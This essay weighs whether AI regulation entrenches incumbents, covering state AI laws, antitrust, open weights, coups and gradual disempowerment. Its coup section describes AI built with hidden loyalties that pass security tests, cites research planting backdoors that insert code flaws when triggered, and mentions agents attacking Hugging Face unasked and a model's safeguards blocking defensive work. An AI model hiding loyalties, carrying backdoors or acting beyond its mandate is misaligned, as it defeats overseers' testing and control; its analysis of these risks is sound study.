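In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

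Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This second reply is weaker because it doesn't address start-ups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic.

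The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that an AI regulator would handicap the United States against China and would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Readers can check Amodei's claim against the texts of the laws.

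### Whom the state laws cover

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Safety tests, outside audits, ability to shut a model down | 10% of the cost of training, more for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Those who train with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million of revenue | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
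| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, in force from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

At the speed used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Few start-ups could afford to cross that threshold. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since a developer that crosses the threshold but has little revenue must still publish basic facts about its new models and report serious incidents. SB 53 also counts the computing power used in a model's original training, so it is not entirely clear how the law treats a start-up that modifies someone else's frontier model.

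The duties are mostly paperwork. If a company needed ten more employees at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 covers in full. Rules on how people use AI can be harder on small companies. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI product, such as software for screening job applicants, might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality controls in the EU's draft AI Act, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain them. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) explains that Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to regulate harmful uses and leave model development alone. Such rules could apply to thousands of small companies that SB 53 doesn't cover, depending on how legislators write them.

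The theory also fits poorly with the companies' lobbying. Large companies that expected these laws to protect them should have supported them, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic helped to revise the bill and then said only that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The Decoder describes Anthropic as the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly. OpenAI, one of the largest companies in the industry, made the Little Tech argument when its head of global affairs urged the governor not to drive start-ups out of the state.

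Companies can also capture a law by weakening it, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call "corrosive capture". The RAISE Act may be an example. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated lower figures. Weak rules hurt the public without shutting out any start-ups, so opponents of regulation seldom mention this form of capture.

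Exempting small companies also carries risks. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. Under SB 53, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell could train a frontier model and avoid most of the law's duties. Legislators who want to prevent both regulatory capture and catastrophe have to accept some risk of each.

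Sacks's case is stronger against requiring approval before release, which none of these laws does. Amodei now wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would lose $30 million if it waited 90 days to release its only model, while a large company could keep selling its older ones. A government could reduce this harm by paying for the tests and letting developers release a model if officials miss a deadline.

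### What happened in other industries

Evidence from other industries supports the first premise. In a 1990 study, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that small American drug companies became much less productive at research after Congress tightened the rules for approving new drugs in 1962. Thomas also found that large companies lost less productivity and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Stephen Ryan found in 2012 that tougher clean-air rules had made it more expensive to enter the cement industry, which helped existing producers and hurt consumers.

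The EU's 2018 privacy law had a similar effect on digital markets. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites dropped 15 per cent of their outside technology suppliers within a week. They dropped small suppliers more often, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the same law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

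The evidence from banking is weaker than Andreessen claims. He says big banks co-opted the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and are now much larger. But several had grown by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the act existed. The number of new banks opening each year did fall after the crisis, from more than 100 to a handful. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three quarters of the fall would have happened without new regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

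In a 2018 study of the whole American economy, Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that start-up rates had not fallen more in heavily regulated industries than in others. Tabarrok is a libertarian economist who has often criticised regulators, so he had no obvious wish to clear them. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic found that compliance takes the largest share of the wage bill in companies with around 500 employees. Smaller companies often have exemptions, and larger ones can spread the cost.

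Kahn compares AI with restaurants, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite its food safety rules. But even without regulation, a frontier model costs far more to train than a restaurant does to open. Whether a rule keeps companies out depends on how much it adds to the cost of entry. The $3 million of paperwork is about 2 per cent of a $140 million training run, and is unlikely to deter anyone who can pay for the run. In the drug industry, the trials that regulators require make up much of the cost of entry. If AI regulators demanded similar trials, the drug industry's history would be a better guide than the banks'.

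### Open weights as a check on power

The programmer Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an influential case for open models and against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a rule demanding that guarantee would force companies to keep their models to themselves and sell access through a restricted service. The companies' own staff could still study, retrain and use the full model, including to build the next one. Everyone else would fall behind, and some would turn to bribery or theft to get a copy. A licensing board, he writes, would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

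Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, licensing will be unnecessary but tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks licensing will give it to a few organisations and perhaps destroy free society. He concludes that licensing does the most harm in the case it is meant for. But giving everyone the model would also be most dangerous in that case. Howard answers that most people are not malicious and that defenders with full access will outnumber attackers. Outnumbering attackers helps if defenders can act in time, but one person is enough to release a virus.

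He also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test, is a counterexample. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) makes a more useful distinction between releasing a model's weights and deploying the model, which a company can do internally. A rule about internal deployment could cover tests like OpenAI's without stopping anyone from publishing weights.

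Yann LeCun made the political version of the argument in October 2023. He accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry, and said that a small number of companies would control AI if their warnings succeeded. His employer, Meta, was then giving away its own models. He also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which admits that people can abuse open models but says the same of closed ones. Its 1,821 signatories include an Andreessen Horowitz partner, the head of Mistral, which sells AI models, and campaigners against discrimination by algorithms. This mix suggests that Yandle's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, who have moral and commercial motives respectively, can also form against regulation.

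The usual reply is that nobody can recall a released model. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, answers that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". This overstates the case, because criminals can open accounts too. Cutting them off protects people until an open model becomes equally capable. If open models trail by six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates Chinese models do, defenders have about that much extra time to prepare. This may be enough to repair software, but The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* quotes Amodei as saying defences against an engineered pandemic would take years.

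Open models can help defenders as well. Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model to respond to the attack on its systems, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

Openness also spreads the use of AI more than the ability to build it. Krikorian cites a Mozilla estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work, so they already give many customers an alternative. But Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model he mentions, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips, which together cost more than half a million dollars. A university or a medium-sized company can afford to buy or rent the chips, but neither could train the next Kimi. If the companies releasing such models stopped, their users would keep the old ones and slowly fall behind.

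The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warned against "premature restrictions". More than 270 companies signed it within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) refused to sign but denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He added that a ban would mainly shield American AI companies, including his own, from competition, which someone seeking regulation for profit would not normally admit.

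His proposed tests could still favour closed models. A closed developer can pass a test by adding filters that refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so an honest tester has to measure what the model can do without them. Two equally capable models could then get different results, and above some level of capability only closed models would pass. This could be justified if the danger is a pandemic virus, but it would give closed developers the protection that Howard feared. Sacks, who says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", would have to explain why that danger is worth accepting.

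### When companies agree to slow down

Companies could also restrain AI by agreeing among themselves, as Amodei has proposed. That would look even more like a cartel, whose members agree to produce less. America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, including most agreements to limit output, without asking whether they did any good.

Safety is a poor legal defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. An American engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the association, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make an exception.

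| What the AI companies do | Probable position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One pauses on its own | Lawful |
| Several share test methods or warnings about attacks | Usually lawful |
| Several lobby Congress for a compulsory pause | Lawful |
| Several agree on a safety test to pass before release | Depends on how it affects competition and outsiders |
| Several agree to delay releases or limit training | Probably illegal without an exemption |

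Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious when competitors coordinate. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that met to slow dangerous research could likewise agree to spend less on safety.

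Standards can also exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the scheme. An AI standard written only by the leading AI developers could exclude their competitors in the same way.

Congress could exempt a slowdown from antitrust law and require officials to attend the meetings, publish the terms and set an end date. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

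The White House Accord of September 2026 is much looser. Its reported terms appear to let each company decide how strict its internal controls are and what to do if its auditor finds a problem. They set no common limit on training or release, so no signatory can count on the others to slow down. But a voluntary accord can't suspend the Sherman Act, and leaving out a common limit probably keeps the signatories out of trouble with antitrust law. The accord would become a barrier to smaller companies if the government later favored signatories, for instance by buying AI only from them.

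### Money and motives

Investors who oppose AI rules have spent heavily on politics. Andreessen and Horowitz say they support or oppose politicians based on each politician's position on Little Tech, regardless of party. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that their firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees by July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, which represents the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic candidate.

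In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a committee with more than $100 million to spend against strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sacks could fairly call Anthropic's donation an attempt to buy regulation, though Leading the Future had more than five times as much to spend opposing it.

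Most participants in the open-weight dispute have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft wants its customers to have cheaper models. AI Central observes that Anthropic's preferred policies, including action against companies that copy its models' abilities, match its commercial position. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) notes that his venture firm has invested in the company.

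These interests are a reason to discount what people say when we have to take their word for it. If an executive would call his models safe whether or not they were, his saying so is very weak evidence that they are. But when someone makes an argument, anyone can check its premises. Andreessen accepts this in principle, writing that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives.

DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows why. The chemical company was the world's largest maker of these gases, which were destroying the ozone layer, and for years it opposed limits on them. In 1986 it backed international limits, partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes, which made it a bootlegger by Yandle's definition. But the Baptists were right about the danger to the ozone layer, which has begun to recover since governments agreed the first limits in 1987.

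## Whether continued development itself concentrates power

People who fear concentrated control usually assume that control of AI would stay spread out if governments left it alone. Suppose restraint raises the chance of a lasting tyranny from 2 per cent to 5. That is a reason against restraint only if leaving AI alone would raise the chance by less.

### What a lead in computing buys

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A developer that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $100 from each of 10 million customers, but only $1 from each of a billion. These economies of scale tend to leave a market with few producers, just as two companies make nearly all large airliners.

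Chips matter after training too, because anyone can copy an open-weight model but needs hardware to run each copy. A university with 18 H100 chips can run one copy of Kimi, while a company with a million of them could run about 55,000. If such models could replace skilled workers, the company would have a far larger workforce than the university, even though both use the same model.

A lead also becomes more valuable when AI does AI research. Suppose models double in capability every year. A company six months behind has a model about 70 per cent as capable as the leader's. If using AI for research speeds this up to a doubling every month, a company still six months behind has a model one sixty-fourth as capable. The gap would shrink again once progress slowed, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly, for instance by disabling its rivals' computers or buying up the supply of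 chips.

### Who gained from earlier machines

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use a thousand years of history to dispute what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better machines automatically make workers better off. They argue that wages rise only if a machine makes employers want more workers and those workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. A factory that replaces 90 of its 100 workers with machines and produces the same amount has ten times the output per worker, but no reason to hire anyone.

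In medieval England, lords and abbeys owned most mills and made peasants pay to use them. When a clergyman near Bury St Edmunds built his own windmill, the local abbot ordered him to pull it down. The cotton gin of 1793 made cotton so profitable that planters extended slavery across the American South. British wages barely rose in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, and working hours got longer. Workers did much better after the mid-nineteenth century, when new industries needed more of them and they gained unions and votes.

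Acemoglu and Johnson chose these cases, and a defender of technology could cite the printing press, which ended the Church's control over the copying of books. The history is a good reason to doubt that technology spreads power by itself, but it doesn't show that AI must concentrate it. Acemoglu and Johnson think societies can choose which outcome they get, and they recommend breaking up the largest technology companies, taxing wages and machinery more equally and subsidising tools that make workers more useful.

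### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Nobody can seize a country alone. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders so reluctantly that lawmakers could meet and vote down the decree within hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems, which would pass security tests and turn against the government once the army had deployed them. Or a few people with sole access to a much stronger model could use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they could take power.

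Replacing people with AI can make a coup more likely to succeed because fewer people are in a position to refuse. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, and fails if any of them refuses. Its chance of success is less than 1 per cent. If AI that never refuses does the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60 per cent.

There is some evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. However, the researchers planted the behaviour to study it, and nobody has found a secret loyalty in a commercial model.

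The argument's weakest assumption is that the AI will obey. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do, and a plotter who relied on agents like those might lose control of the coup. Successful alignment research would reduce the danger of AI that obeys nobody, but it would also make AI more useful to a dictator. A plotter might also attempt a coup with unreliable AI and accidentally hand power to it.

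Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Some forms of restraint would work against these proposals. A company that stops releasing its strongest model but keeps using it internally protects the public from criminals, but it also gives its own leaders the exclusive access that the three researchers fear.

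### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of AI's effect on political power come from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI and counted what local police bought from them.

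When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both, so the economists also estimated the effect using only unrest that they could predict from the weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. That estimate was roughly twice as large.

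They used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Certain weather conditions made protests more likely, but their effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller in districts where police owned one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. The effect was about half as large where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, so machines had begun to replace some of the officers who might refuse an order.

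The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract in a district with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for private customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending on repression therefore helped fund better AI, which then made repression easier.

Beraja and colleagues warn that China's stability doesn't yet rest mainly on AI. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the test it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In November 2022 crowds protested against Covid lockdowns in many Chinese cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The study shows that AI helped an existing dictatorship control protest, but it doesn't show that AI would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

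### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anybody plotting to take it. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. A ruler needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. If AI did all this work, rulers would lose much of their reason to educate citizens or listen to them.

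The US government depends on its citizens for most of its revenue. In 2024 more than four fifths came from personal income and payroll taxes, much of it on wages. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, the state would resemble what political scientists call a rentier state, which gets its money from oil and can ignore its people. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then rely on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

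Competition drives this process, which is a serious problem for the control argument because it treats competition as a protection. Companies let AI make their decisions because their rivals do, and armies automate because their enemies do. A thousand competing developers could produce this outcome as easily as one. Power might end up with a network of AI systems that nobody could direct, rather than with a dictator.

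The evidence behind the comparison with oil is disputed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, since few still work and none serve as conscripts, yet rich states spend heavily on them. But pensioners can vote, and their countries still depend on their children's work, so they don't show how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need.

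*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, observes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Voters could interrupt that progress, and they would have more time to notice a slow decline in their influence than a coup. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each step would look worthwhile, since automated services might be cheaper and crime lower. They suggest human oversight of important decisions and limits on what AI may own, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would grow faster. Rules binding on every country would solve this, but they would need some of the international enforcement that opponents of restraint fear.

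### How widely people share AI now

So far, AI has also spread quickly, according to 2024 and 2025 figures from Stanford University's AI Index, the research institute Epoch AI, and a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists. More recently, Amodei estimated that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, and Mozilla estimated that open models do about a third of the world's AI work.

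| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT | From $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of words), November 2022 to October 2024 (Stanford) |
| Average delay before open-weight models match the best model's test scores | About three months, October 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| People using ChatGPT each week | 700 million, or about a tenth of the world's adults, July 2025 (OpenAI) |

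Competition has lasted too. Despite the enormous fixed costs, several American companies remain within months of one another, and no monopoly has formed in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. This is the best evidence against the argument from economies of scale. New developers can also enter more cheaply than they once could. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points to DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight Chinese model that cost only $6 million to train, though that figure excludes the research before the final training run.

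But these figures measure different things, and some are weak evidence about power. The 700 million people who used ChatGPT depended on one company, which could change or withdraw the model for all of them overnight. The price fell for a model of fixed quality, which by 2024 was well behind the best. A cheap older model can still help a journalist search a ministry's documents, even if the ministry has a better one, but it would be much less useful against an army with thousands of times more computing power.

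AI computing power is concentrated. A 2025 study of large AI computers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three quarters of the machines' combined performance and China had 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are rough because the study covered only a fraction of the world's chips. Hundreds of millions of people can now use AI and many organisations can run it, but only a few can build the strongest systems or run them on a vast scale.

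### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Buterin considers it reasonable to fear both AI and whoever might restrain it. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarises his view that technology usually benefits humanity but AI could be an exception. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits him with combining ideas that people often see as conflicting.

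Buterin calls his position d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, without putting anyone in charge. In a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that every part is needed. Decentralised technology without better defence leaves everyone open to attack until a strongman offers protection. Centrally controlled defence fails if the people in control are the source of the danger. A society that tries to stay safe by halting development will fall behind whoever cheats.

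The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for the world to finish building its defences. His first answer is to hold the users of AI, and the companies that build or deploy it, liable for the harm it causes. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it. Under that rule, a company like Hugging Face could be both the victim of an attack and partly liable for what the attackers did next.

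If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that governments should build this shutdown mechanism rather than slow AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*.

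This is a good answer to one premise of the control argument, that whoever restrains AI will have the best AI almost to itself. The three bodies could stop the chips but couldn't keep them running only for themselves. Any one of them could still stop the world's AI by mistake, or threaten to stop it deliberately to get something else.

Cheating is a bigger problem. If a pause switched off 95 per cent of the world's computing power, a country that had secretly kept unlocked chips worth 3 per cent of the original total would hold 60 per cent of what was left. The brake would also weaken with time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the same chips could do eight times as much after two years of research. Developers could then do 80 per cent as much as before the pause if it had cut computing power by 90 per cent, but only 8 per cent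 as much if it had cut it by 99 per cent. Buterin accepts that both the brake and liability are temporary, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

### Attack and defence in biology and software

The brake is meant to give defenders time to prepare, so d/acc depends on whether they can win. In biology they start at a disadvantage, since one person can release a virus and everyone else has to be protected. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Governments have since set a goal of having vaccines ready in 100 days. If an engineered virus started with one infection and cases doubled every three days, it would reach almost everybody within that time.

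Buterin therefore puts more weight on air filters, ventilation and cheap testing, which can slow a virus nobody has seen before. If these measures stretched the doubling time from three days to 12, one infection would become only about 320 in 100 days, and a vaccine could arrive in time. Putting a filter in every school also gives nobody power over the pupils. But owners would have to install this equipment in millions of buildings before an attack, while somebody would need only an afternoon to copy an open-weight model that helps design viruses. Until the filters are in place, giving everyone the strongest biological models helps attackers more than defenders.

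Software is more promising for defenders. A company can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every customer. A defender with the same AI as the attacker will tend to find the same flaws, and if he looks first, he can fix them before anyone exploits them. This is a reason to give defenders new models a few months before everyone else, which is a mild form of restraint. But it is hard to get people to install the repairs. Microsoft fixed the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack began in May 2017, but WannaCry still infected some 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals.

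Wide access to AI is safer for some abilities than for others. A developer could give a model that finds software flaws to every hospital and bank soon after finishing it. It is better to hold back a model that can design a pandemic virus while people build defences, even though this leaves a few organisations with a dangerous ability. Anyone who fears those organisations should want outsiders to inspect them.

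### Who controls AI, and how fast it develops

Slowing AI down can gather power in a few hands, and so can letting it run. The effect depends on whom a policy slows:

| Policy | Likely effect on who holds power |
|---|---|
| Slow only the leading developer | Its rivals catch up |
| Pause large training runs everywhere | Smaller developers catch up with the best existing models |
| Pause companies but exempt the army | The state gains on everyone else |
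| Stop releases but allow internal use | The leading developers gain on everyone else |
| Speed up all AI research | The leader pulls further ahead if AI improves AI |

Fear of concentrated control is therefore a reason to limit what any person or group can do with AI. A government could forbid its army to depend on a single supplier or to run systems that one official can command alone. Legislators could require AI companies to keep records of what their executives ask unreleased models to do, and to let outside auditors read those records. None of these rules depends on AI developing quickly, and they might be easier to pass before armies and ministries rely on the systems.

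Someone who fears tyranny above all should reject both a pause that exempts the army and a race that one company is likely to win. They need a different reason to want AI sooner, such as growth or earlier cures.
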